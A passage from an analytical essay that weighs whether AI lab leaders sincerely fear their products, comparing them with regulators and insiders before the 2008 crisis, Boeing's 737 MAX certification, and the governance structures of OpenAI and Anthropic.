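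Alexander considers all three readings clearly false and offers three replies. The first is that experts without ties to the big companies worry just as much. He cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted society to give safety research more priority.

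Those figures depend on how the questions are worded and who replies. In the previous round, which Grace's team ran in late 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and only about 15% of the researchers invited took part. "About half" is therefore safer than "over half". The figures Alexander quotes also do not compare academics with company staff, so they do not support his claim that the two groups are equally concerned. He says that the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had no affiliation with a major AI company when they began their warnings, although he also says that Hinton left Google in order to give them.

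Even with these corrections, the reply refutes the idea that companies invented the fear, because hundreds of academics with no shares in Anthropic hold it too. But a company can exploit a fear it did not invent, and the survey provides no evidence on whether companies do this.

The second reply is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This works well for Amodei, who was talking about cooperation between labs in 2017, when he was an employee with no obvious commercial gain from it. Altman's record is more mixed. He asked for regulation nine months before OpenAI existed, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) was still calling him a leading proponent of acceleration last July. Even somebody who sincerely feared superintelligence in 2013 may find in 2026 that the fear suits his company, and he may then voice it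 more often or attach it to the remedies that burden him least.

Alexander's last reply is that faking fear to advertise AI would be "incredibly dumb". This argument is fairly strong. By September members of Congress were begging for a chance to act against AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. A company that only wanted to advertise its product would be unlikely to choose a message that might get the product banned. It also wouldn't want its staff to post statements like the one Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made that month in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and admitted that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

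Huang's behaviour does not fit the hype theory well. If fear sold AI, he should be spreading it, since Nvidia sells hardware to nearly everyone in the industry, yet he puts the risk at zero. His behaviour fits the capture theory much better, because rules that reduced the number of labs would leave Nvidia with fewer customers.

The reply's weakness is timing. In 2015, a businessman who warned of extinction gained little except ridicule. By September 2026 the public was already frightened, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A company in that position could sensibly endorse mild rules to head off severe ones. The early warnings are therefore better evidence of belief than the September ones, though they are far less detailed.

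### Belief, accuracy and action

A leader can be sincere and wrong. Judging by what he bought, the average mortgage manager in 2005 sincerely believed house prices would hold up. Whether Amodei truly expects a dangerous botnet within a year or is lying does not change how likely one is.

Lab leaders who sincerely fear AI may still fail to act on that fear, though many people assume that sincerity guarantees action. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) gives the natural reaction to people who think they may be under three years from an AI that could destroy the world and who build it at full speed: "Is this some kind of death cult?" The essay replies to Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026), where SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander would prefer a global pause. If nobody can arrange one, he wants the labs that care about safety to be in front, so that they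 can use their lead for alignment research and release their system at the last possible moment before a careless rival catches up.

Someone who accepts that argument can fear AI intensely and still work on it, so building AI is weak evidence of insincerity. Doing so may still be a terrible decision. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Buterin objects that Alexander's careful plan and the crude nationalist one are the same in practice, since both have the supposed good guys accelerate.

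To find out whether leaders believe what they say, it helps to look for acts that they would have had strong reason to avoid if they didn't. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a chief executive fears his own product. Signing a warning takes little effort and brings good publicity, so perhaps 90% of sincere executives and 70% of insincere ones would sign. A signature then raises the observer's estimate only to 56% (0.9 ÷ 1.6). If 40% of sincere executives and 5% of insincere ones would delay a valuable product for safety's sake, a delay raises the estimate from 50% to 89% (0.40 ÷ 0.45).

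The percentages are made up, but they show that making a sacrifice is much stronger evidence of sincerity than not making one is of insincerity. If the executive does not delay the product, the estimate that they are sincere falls only to 39% (0.60 ÷ 1.55), because most sincere executives would not have delayed it either.

Few acts by the leaders or their companies pass this test cleanly. The table lists the main candidates, with one employee's for comparison.

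| Act | Cost | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts training after the Hugging Face breach (July 2026) | Time lost on a new model | Most firms would stop after a serious security failure |
| OpenAI decides not to go public in 2026 | A large sum from new shareholders, at least for now | Anthropic was ahead, so the shares might have sold badly |
| Anthropic and OpenAI commit to embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Some secrecy, and a risk of embarrassment | The labs can withdraw the access |
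| Daniel Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI and refuses to promise not to criticise it (2024) | He risked about $2 million in shares | Hard to find one |

*Acts as described by Axios, Berkowitz, ABC News and Alexander.*

It is unclear how much training OpenAI paused after the breach. Axios reports Altman as saying that the breach forced the company to pause its model training, while Semafor reports only that it stopped training the model involved. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public and could do that work better as a private company. That is probably the most expensive decision any of these leaders has publicly justified by safety, but companies often make the same decision for ordinary business reasons.

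Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for the sake of its mission. If so, those choices would be the best evidence available that he means what he says, but outsiders have to judge how much the company gave up each time. Against this, Karpf points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

The pacing plan is weak evidence that Amodei is afraid, because he designed it so that labs would give up little. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, and at Dreamforce he said that customers were getting only 5 to 10% of the value AI could offer, so the market could keep growing. That makes the plan easier for rivals to accept, but a chief executive who didn't fear AI could also support it comfortably.

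### How they differ from the insiders of 2008

The leaders of frontier labs are creating the risk they say they fear, so each can halt his own company's most dangerous work. Susan Bies never had that power at the Federal Reserve, because the central bankers and supervisors of 2008 oversaw a risk that other people had created. Countrywide's executives, like the lab leaders, made the dangerous product themselves, but their company did not tell the public that its loans might wreck the economy.

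Lab leaders' warnings are harder to interpret than those of William White and Claudio Borio because lab leaders have money at stake, whereas White and Borio's salaries at the Bank for International Settlements did not depend on American mortgages. An AI executive has reasons to exaggerate the danger, if doing so impresses investors or burdens rivals, and reasons to understate it, if an honest account would require them to stop. Since the bias might run in either direction, readers cannot simply correct for it. Nor can researchers test these leaders' beliefs by repeating the study of bankers' houses, because no investment pays out after human extinction.

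Before 2008, most insiders failed to notice the danger, believe it or warn others. The lab leaders warn in public, so if they are sincere, they have apparently done all three. Any failure would then come later, in using the power they hold or in getting others to comply.

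## Limits of mandate and authority

Officials who fail to stop a disaster often say afterwards that they lacked the power. Some did lack it, some claimed a power that rival agencies said was not theirs, and some had undisputed power but didn't use it. Accounts of the 2008 financial crisis tend to confuse these situations, which need different remedies. Officials who lack power need a new law. When agencies dispute who holds a power, a court or legislature has to decide, and it may decide that nobody does. When an office doesn't use the powers it already has, a new law may only add another unused power.

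### King's sermons and burials

Mervyn King, who governed the Bank of England during the crisis, complained about the Bank's limited power in a speech to bankers at the Mansion House in London. King (2009) said that Parliament had just made the Bank responsible for financial stability, but that it could only speak and use new powers to deal with failing banks. He compared it to a church whose congregation "attends weddings and burials but ignores the sermons in between". The Financial Services Authority supervised the banks, so King could warn a bank that it was taking too much risk but could not order it to stop.

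He described the law correctly, but his conclusion also depended on his view, stated in the same speech, that the Bank should use its interest rate only to keep money stable. A governor who agreed with White and Borio about raising rates against a credit boom would have had another tool, though a crude one, since it raises the cost of borrowing for every household and firm in order to restrain some banks.

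King also stood to gain from the complaint, since it was an argument for giving the Bank more power. Parliament eventually did so in the Financial Services Act 2012, which moved bank supervision to the Bank and set up a committee there that can direct regulators to act against risks to the whole system. The Act came five years after the run on Northern Rock, the first British bank to fall in the crisis.

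### What Brooksley Born asked

Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, from 1996 to 1999. A future is a contract that fixes today the price of a later trade. American law made most futures illegal unless they traded on a regulated exchange. In the 1980s banks built a large private business in swaps, in which two parties exchange streams of payments, such as fixed interest payments for ones that move with market rates. Swaps served the same economic purposes as futures, but no agency had comprehensive oversight of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*.

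In January 1993, before Born arrived, the CFTC exempted swaps from most of the law if the parties were institutions or very rich individuals, negotiated the main terms case by case, and did not trade them on anything resembling an exchange. The bans on fraud and manipulation still applied.

Five years later the market had outgrown those conditions. By mid-1997 the main types of swap had a notional amount, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, of $28.7 trillion, more than two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. The contracts themselves were worth perhaps 3% of that, or $860 billion. Some users of derivatives had also suffered large losses. Orange County in California had gone bankrupt after speculating in them, and Procter & Gamble had sued its bank for fraud.

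On 7 May 1998 Born's agency, the CFTC, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a "concept release", in which a regulator asks for information before deciding whether to propose any rules. The staff asked the public dozens of questions, including whether swap dealers should have to register, keep records or hold a minimum of capital. They also asked whether credit ratings already gave customers enough information about a dealer's ability to pay, and whether the agency should allow clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the two sides of every trade and pays what is owed if one of them defaults, which protects each side from the other but concentrates the risk in the clearing house.

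The release was much milder than Born's reputation today as the regulator who tried to rein in derivatives would suggest. Her staff wrote that they had "no preconceived result in mind" and would consider loosening the rules as well as tightening them. They thought capital requirements might be unnecessary, given how sophisticated the traders were. Any new restriction would need another round of public comment and would apply only to contracts made afterward.

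### The case against her

Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) responded the same day in *Joint Statement*, expressing "grave concerns" and seriously questioning whether the CFTC had jurisdiction. Robert Rubin was Treasury secretary, Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve, and Arthur Levitt chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and bonds. With Born, they made up the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, so every other member had publicly opposed her.

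Their legal argument was better than its reputation. Hawke, a Treasury under secretary, set it out for the House banking committee:

1. The law banned most futures traded off an exchange but never defined a future.
2. For ten years Congress and the agencies had deliberately avoided deciding whether swaps were futures. Even the 1992 law that allowed the CFTC to exempt swaps left that open.
3. The CFTC could set conditions for swaps only if many of them were futures. By asking which conditions to set, it implied that they were.
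4. Congress had not allowed the CFTC to exempt private futures based on most company shares and bonds. If swaps were futures, swaps on those securities were illegal, and not even the CFTC could make them legal.

A bank that had lost money on such a swap might then refuse to pay and argue in court that the contract had never been valid. Hawke warned that systemic risk could rise if traders began to fear this on a large scale. He listed some credit derivatives among the contracts in danger, a category that would later include AIG's default swaps.

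Levitt (1998), in *Regarding the Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market and Hybrid Instruments*, added that the CFTC's power to exempt swaps from the law did not include a power to regulate them. Congress had granted the exemption power so that traders could be sure their contracts would be enforceable. In his view, Born was turning the conditions for exemption into rules for a market that Congress had never assigned to her. He also pointed out that futures exchanges set prices that everyone else relies on, which is why manipulation there is so harmful. Private swaps do not set such prices.

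The market argument was that swap dealers could easily move to London. Hawke reported that some had begun to, that a software company had chosen Britain because American rules looked unstable, and that dealers were withdrawing products that protected farm businesses against price changes. He got most of this from market participants, who wanted Congress to stop Born.

### Her answer

Born (1998), in *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, replied to the same committee on 24 July that her jurisdiction depended on the type of contract, regardless of where it traded. Her position had good support in a 1994 document, in which the Working Group, to which Greenspan and Levitt already belonged, told Congress that the CFTC's authority to reconsider its exemptions and add conditions "can always be drawn upon". In March 1998, two months before the release, Rubin had written on the group's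 behalf that each agency would continue to decide its own role.

Born's staff had looked for signs that the release had disrupted the market and found none. She did not believe that an official examination could dislocate a market of this size. She also quoted Greenspan, who had remarked on the day of the joint statement that nobody would know how vulnerable the derivatives market was "until we have it really tested". When she testified in the Senate six days later, she added his latest forecast, that losses on derivatives would "mushroom" in the next serious downturn. Greenspan apparently saw much of the risk, but he disagreed with Born about whether the government should do anything about it.

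The three officials asked Congress for a law that would have the Working Group study the market for a year, bar the CFTC from restricting swaps in the meantime, and legalize the doubtful swaps on shares and bonds. Born objected that no other agency could step in for hers in a crisis, because parts of the market fell under the CFTC alone. She also suspected the other agencies of trying to take over the CFTC's powers. She testified that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had told a House hearing in June that Congress should take authority over private derivatives from the CFTC and divide it among them.

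Born probably had the better case that she could ask her questions. The Treasury was reasonably concerned that contracts might not hold up in court, but this supported only the third part of the bill. Congress could have declared existing swaps enforceable without changing the CFTC's authority. Hawke would have replied that the prospect of new rules was driving business abroad. That may be true, but it is an argument against any agency regulating swaps, not just the CFTC.

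### From LTCM to the law of 2000

By late July Born had agreed to take no action until the following year, as Levitt told the Senate. But the agency kept its questions open and extended the deadline for answers to 13 October (CFTC, 1998).

In September 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed, and its main trading partners put up $3.6 billion to rescue it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that neither those trading partners nor federal regulators had known how large its positions were. Reporting rules, one of the subjects in Born's release, could have given them that information. Greenspan told Congress that a default could have caused large losses for firms that had never dealt with the fund.

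Congress nevertheless put a six-month moratorium on the CFTC into a spending bill in October 1998, according to POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. Born left office in 1999. The Working Group, by then under Rubin's successor Lawrence Summers, recommended broad deregulation, and in December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. The CFTC and the SEC had fought over who had authority over private derivatives, and the Act removed these contracts from the oversight of both, except that the SEC could pursue fraud in some of them. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have made the contracts illegal. Over the next seven and a half years, their notional amount grew more than sevenfold.

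Rubin later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had personally agreed with Born but the financial industry's opposition had been insurmountable. He said this after the crash, when having agreed with her reflected well on him. If his account is true, the legal dispute was partly a cover for a political one, and Born would not have prevailed even with a clearer statute.

### What her questions might have changed

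Born sat on the commission from 2009 to 2011 (Born, 2013), so its sympathetic account of her is not independent. Hennessey, who dissented from that account, lists unregulated derivatives, housing policy and flows of money from abroad among several "single causes" that people kept urging on the commissioners.

Rules on collateral could have mattered most. Suppose a firm insures $100 billion of securities against default for a yearly fee of 0.1%, or $100 million. If it puts up no money in advance, the fee looks like pure profit, which encourages the firm to sell more. If a rule makes it set aside 3%, or $3 billion, and tying up this money costs 5% a year, the firm pays $150 million a year. It then loses money unless it raises its price. AIG sold its swaps without initial collateral, and a rule of this kind would probably have kept the business much smaller.

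There are good reasons to doubt that Born's release would have led to such a rule in time. Her staff leaned against capital requirements. They expected clearing houses to handle simple contracts that were easy to price, whereas AIG insured complicated mortgage products that almost nobody could price. Default swaps were also a small part of the market in 1998, so rules written then would have been designed for interest-rate and currency contracts. The release did not address careless mortgage lending or overnight borrowing either, so Lehman Brothers could have failed under any rules the CFTC was likely to write.

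The loss of authority in 2000 probably did more harm than the loss of the release. A regulator that still had jurisdiction in 2005 could have noticed the growth in default swaps and asked who was selling them. But it might not have done so, just as the Federal Reserve was making little use of its clear authority over mortgages at the time.

### Gramlich and the mortgage rules

In 1994 Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act, or HOEPA, after reports that lenders were stripping elderly homeowners of the value in their houses. The Act restricted very expensive refinancing and home-improvement loans. It also directed the Federal Reserve to ban mortgage practices it found unfair or deceptive.

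In 2000 Fed staff proposed a rule that would have effectively barred lenders from making any mortgage based on the value of the house without regard to whether the borrower could repay. Officials rejected it and settled in December 2001 for a narrower rule, which counted a much-abused type of insurance towards the cost of a loan and lowered the interest rate at which the protections of the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act began. Lenders largely dropped the insurance. But they also cut their rates by about two percentage points, which kept most loans just below the new threshold, Gramlich recalled in *Oral History Interview* (2007). In 2005 the Act covered only about 36,000 loans, less than half of 1% of that year's refinancing and home-improvement lending, according to Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024).

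In July 2008, when there was hardly any subprime lending left to regulate, the Fed finally required lenders across the subprime market to check that borrowers could repay. It used power it had held since Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act in 1994, so it could have issued a similar rule years earlier.

Edward Gramlich, one of the Fed's seven governors, led its work on consumer protection and wanted the Fed to do more. He supported a staff plan to examine the mortgage companies owned by big banking groups. Those companies made many subprime loans, and the Fed oversaw their parents but did not routinely inspect them. Gramlich called the plan the one important consumer proposal he could not get past Greenspan, the chairman. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quotes what he told the Wall Street Journal about Greenspan: "He was opposed to it, so I did not really pursue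 it."

Gramlich knew how to pursue a policy change. When he wanted to fix an old oddity in the rate at which the Fed lends to banks, Greenspan agreed but said he would not do the work himself. Gramlich got staff to write papers, spoke at the regional presidents' dinners, lobbied every one of the presidents, and won. On mortgages, the Fed had the power to act, but Greenspan objected. Gramlich had one of the board's seven votes and found little support among the other members.

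Greenspan, who later admitted a "flaw" in his view of how markets work, had plausible reasons. He argued that a rule does little good without inspectors, and that the Fed had no authority to inspect independent mortgage companies. Gramlich accepted this argument, comparing the mortgage business to a city with a law against murder but no police. He said that Congress would have to act before anyone could supervise all the lenders. Greenspan also feared that a half-hearted inspection would serve as a seal of approval. The Fed's lawyers worried that a broad rule would stop honest loans and that lenders would easily get around a precise one, as they had in 2001. Ben Bernanke shared many of these doubts at the time, but later concluded that the Act, although "far from the ideal tool", was probably the best one available.

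The shortage of inspectors is the weakest of these defences. The Fed pays for itself out of the interest on its bonds, so it could have hired more inspectors without asking Congress for money. Officials could also have adopted an imperfect rule rather than none. Sheila Bair, who ran the agency that insures bank deposits, told the commission that the one measure that might have prevented the crisis was a Fed rule requiring every lender to document that borrowers could repay. She may have been overconfident, but Arthur Burns and Paul Volcker had already shown that two Fed chairmen could use the same powers against inflation very differently.

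Other officials did act, but met federal opposition. North Carolina and then many other states passed laws against predatory lending, but two federal bank regulators insisted that the institutions they supervised were exempt from such state laws. Lisa Madigan, the attorney general of Illinois, testified that federal regulators had implicitly endorsed the practices as legal by refusing to act.

### Silicon Valley Bank

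After 2008, Congress gave regulators stronger powers over large banks, but Silicon Valley Bank still failed in March 2023. It had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers noticed the losses and rushed to withdraw their money.

Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure to determine, among other things, whether supervisors had sufficient tools (Federal Reserve, 2023). The Federal Reserve Board (2023) blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that Fed supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them.

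According to KQED, the review also blamed changes in 2019 that had exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and a cultural shift towards less assertive supervision. An examiner in California could have the legal power to press the bank and still expect little approval from her superiors for using it. Barr had an interest in blaming the 2019 changes, because his predecessor, Randal Quarles, had overseen them. Barr himself had been in the job for about eight months when the bank collapsed.

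### What a lab can do without permission

The chief executive of a frontier lab is in all of these situations at once. Dario Amodei can slow Anthropic, but he has no authority over OpenAI or Google DeepMind, let alone a lab in China. It is disputed whether the American labs are allowed to agree to slow down together.

As far as competition law is concerned, a lab that wants to reduce the danger can do all of the following alone:

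- delay a model's release, or stop training it
- limit how far it uses its own models to build their successors
- move staff and computing power from capabilities to safety research
- admit embedded evaluators and let them publish what they find
- disclose accidents and failed tests promptly
- name in advance the test results that would make it stop, and let an outsider judge whether it has reached them
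- ask governments for binding rules

Some of these steps would cost a great deal of money, and rivals might not slow down. A leader who gives these reasons for not slowing down may be right, but he still has the power to do so, as the Fed had power over mortgages in 2001.

### Antitrust and an agreement to slow down

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to produce less or improve its product more slowly, but if it agrees with its rivals that they will all do so, customers lose the benefit of competition and the agreement may be illegal.

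Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Regulators also have reason to distrust agreements to hold back a technology. In 1969 the government accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled.

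Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for one. Altman was right that a lab needs no waiver to test its own models more carefully or do anything else on the list above. But Amodei was also right to ask, because a lab might well need one before promising a competitor to limit how fast its models improve, which is the second step of his pacing plan.

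On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published that plan, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Public statements alone look like weak evidence, because American courts generally require something that points to an actual agreement, and rivals who say similar things on the same day may merely hold similar opinions. Even a weak lawsuit can frighten a company's lawyers, especially since customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

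In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their concern about an exemption is reasonable, because companies that are allowed to discuss slowing down might also discuss prices or how to keep out newcomers. But the history of swaps shows that guidance doesn't prevent private lawsuits. In 1989 the CFTC announced that it would not regulate most swaps as futures. Hawke recalled that traders stayed nervous because a private party could still challenge a contract in court, and Congress had to pass the 1992 law to calm them. Guidance on AI would similarly tell labs what the government will not prosecute, but their subscribers could still sue.

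Labs can avoid much of the problem by asking for a law that makes every company slow down. The courts protect companies that jointly petition the government, even when the result would restrict competition, and a company can obey such a law without making an agreement with its competitors.

### Waiting for the catastrophe

Axios reported in October 2026 that AI executives expect rules only after a catastrophe. Financial history mostly supports that expectation. Parliament gave the Bank of England new powers after the 2008 crash, and in 2010 Congress restored federal authority over swaps and extended HOEPA to loans for buying a home.

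LTCM is a warning against relying on that pattern. Its near-failure exposed the ignorance that Born had asked about, but the rescue worked, the public lost nothing, and within weeks Congress blocked her agency from issuing new derivatives rules. Legislators could treat the Hugging Face breach in the same way, since it caused no catastrophe either. Rules adopted after a disaster can also be weakened once memories fade, as happened to bank supervision in 2019. An executive who expects regulation to arrive after the first catastrophe also assumes that it will be small enough to recover from.

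## Conflicting roles and conflicting incentives

Some insiders have the power to prevent harm but don't use it, because another part of their job gives them a reason not to. Even an honest, well-meaning person will neglect one of her duties if it is much harder to measure than the other, though people tend to picture this conflict as a greedy executive choosing money over safety.

### Why the hard-to-measure duty loses

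The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employee divides her attention between several tasks, and her employer pays her according to rough measures of how well she did each one. Time spent on one task is lost to the others, so a bigger reward for one discourages work on the rest. An employer who wants two tasks done must make an hour on each worth about the same to the employee. If he can't measure one of them, he may do best to pay a flat salary. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to test scores might neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

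Suppose an executive earns 3 units of reward (pay, praise, a better chance of promotion) for an hour of product work. An hour of safety work earns 10, but only if her superiors notice it, and they notice only 20% of the time because prevented accidents are hard to see. The expected reward for safety work is therefore 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she spends every hour on the product. If her superiors start to notice 25% of the time, the expected reward rises to 2.5 and she still does no safety work. She switches only when the chance passes 30%.

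Real executives shift their effort gradually, because the fiftieth hour on a product usually adds less than the first. But the threshold explains how a company can improve its safety reporting without changing what anyone does.

If she then receives shares that raise the value of an hour of product work to 6, the chance that her safety work is noticed must exceed 60% for it to be the better choice. If product work is worth 12, even certain notice is not enough. Caring about safety for its own sake helps, but she has to care more as the reward for product work rises. When product work earned 3, she needed to value an hour of safety work at just over 1 unit beyond what it paid her. At 6, she needs to value it at more than 4 units beyond what it pays. A sincere founder might put safety first in a small company and stop doing so as the company grows, even though her values haven't changed.

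An employer can respond by measuring safety better, rewarding product work less, or giving safety and product work to different people. Holmström and Milgrom showed why an employer can benefit from putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. Separating the jobs works only if the person responsible for safety does not depend on the product for a living.

### Boeing's engineers and the regulator's signature

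Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had certified the plane, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking. American law lets the FAA delegate such work to "authorized representatives", who examine designs and approve them on its behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. (The bank supervisors whom the Federal Reserve stations inside large banks also work close to the company, but the Fed pays them.)

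The practice is decades old and has a sensible basis, since the FAA could never hire enough engineers who know a new aircraft as well as its makers do. Under the version used at Boeing from 2009, the company chose and managed the representatives itself.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published by the US House transportation committee in September 2020, reports that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and more training, so they decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee authorized to represent the FAA agreed. His duty to the FAA was to ask whether regulators needed to know more about MCAS, but his employer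 would owe Southwest the discount if the answer led to required simulator training.

The committee also obtained an internal survey from 2016, during certification of the MAX. Of the representatives who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. An average across all the representatives probably understates the pressure on the few decisions that could delay the plane, because managers have little reason to pressure an engineer over a routine part.

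The committee found that FAA managers, who are paid by the public rather than by Boeing, had also sided with the company against their own technical experts. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound. The committee's evidence shows that the people best placed to catch the flaws in MCAS had reasons not to look closely, but it doesn't prove that government engineers would have caught them.

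In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each representative individually, created penalties for managers who interfere with them, and barred the FAA from rewarding its own staff for meeting manufacturers' schedules. An expert panel that the same law set up reported in February 2024, a month after a panel blew out of a MAX in flight. It found that Boeing's reorganization had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom to lay off. Congress had raised the chance that someone would notice good safety work without changing who paid for it. (At NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol, the managers who overruled their engineers before the Challenger launch held both jobs themselves.)

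### OpenAI's board without shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board, most of whose members could not own shares, kept control. In principle, this separated the tasks much as Holmström and Milgrom would advise. Executives would grow the company, and people with nothing to gain from its growth could stop them.

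OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and those shares would have been worth little if the company collapsed. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The new directors included Lawrence Summers, who had been Treasury secretary when Congress deregulated swaps.

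The dispute involved more than safety and profit. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The employees may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman, or anger at directors who explained very little. Still, the directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out, because everyone whose cooperation they needed had a stake in the company's growth.

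OpenAI's safety researchers had to compete with other researchers for computing power, much as the executive's two tasks compete for her hours. In July 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. Although the figure was exact, nobody outside the company could check whether the team received it. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

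In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business, but it dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under a compromise reached in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The compromise also removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the directors and about 26% of the shares. Altman received no shares.

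The two states also obtained an unusual rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security matters, so they cannot trade it against profit. This is better than a duty to balance the two, because a director weighing measurable profit against a hoped-for benefit will tend to favour the profit. But almost the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, and the foundation now had roughly $130 billion in OpenAI shares, so its charitable budget also depended on the company's growth.

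### Who can overrule Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance investors' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's lasting good, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the filing an American company must make before selling shares to the public. In theory, shareholders cannot complain merely because directors choose safety over a larger profit.

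In practice, the duty lets directors decide for themselves how to measure benefit to society, according to experts interviewed in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit costs money. A duty that any decision can satisfy does little to protect the public, though it might protect a director who already wanted to do the right thing.

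Anthropic's stronger safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. Ben Bernanke, who was at the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, joined the Trust in June 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Trust's chair as the head of a global health organization and the other two members as a national security expert and a physicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

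The Trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, but it has not always had one in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that in early October the Trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela, the president, and a representative of investors. In a three-three tie, Dario Amodei had the casting vote. The agreement that governs the Trust is also secret, so outsiders can't check how easily others could remove the Trust's powers.

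When Anthropic listed its shares in November, its seven co-founders received a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. This prevents ordinary investors from forcing the company to chase profit, but the co-founders and directors still can. By Mowshowitz's reading, the co-founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign before their board gave way, but Anthropic's would have a legal route. In both companies, the people who could defeat the financially disinterested overseers have the most money at stake.

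KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has also set up a board committee on safety and risk, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. But Anthropic used an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. The rules normally require that committee's members to be independent of management.

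### The shares and the computing bill

According to filing figures cited in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Dario Amodei owned about 240.6 million shares. They were worth about $23 billion at the closing price of $97.17 on 19 November, the first day of trading. The seven co-founders together held around 1.69 billion shares, worth $164 billion. They kept nearly all of them, since existing holders planned to sell fewer than 3% of the shares on offer.

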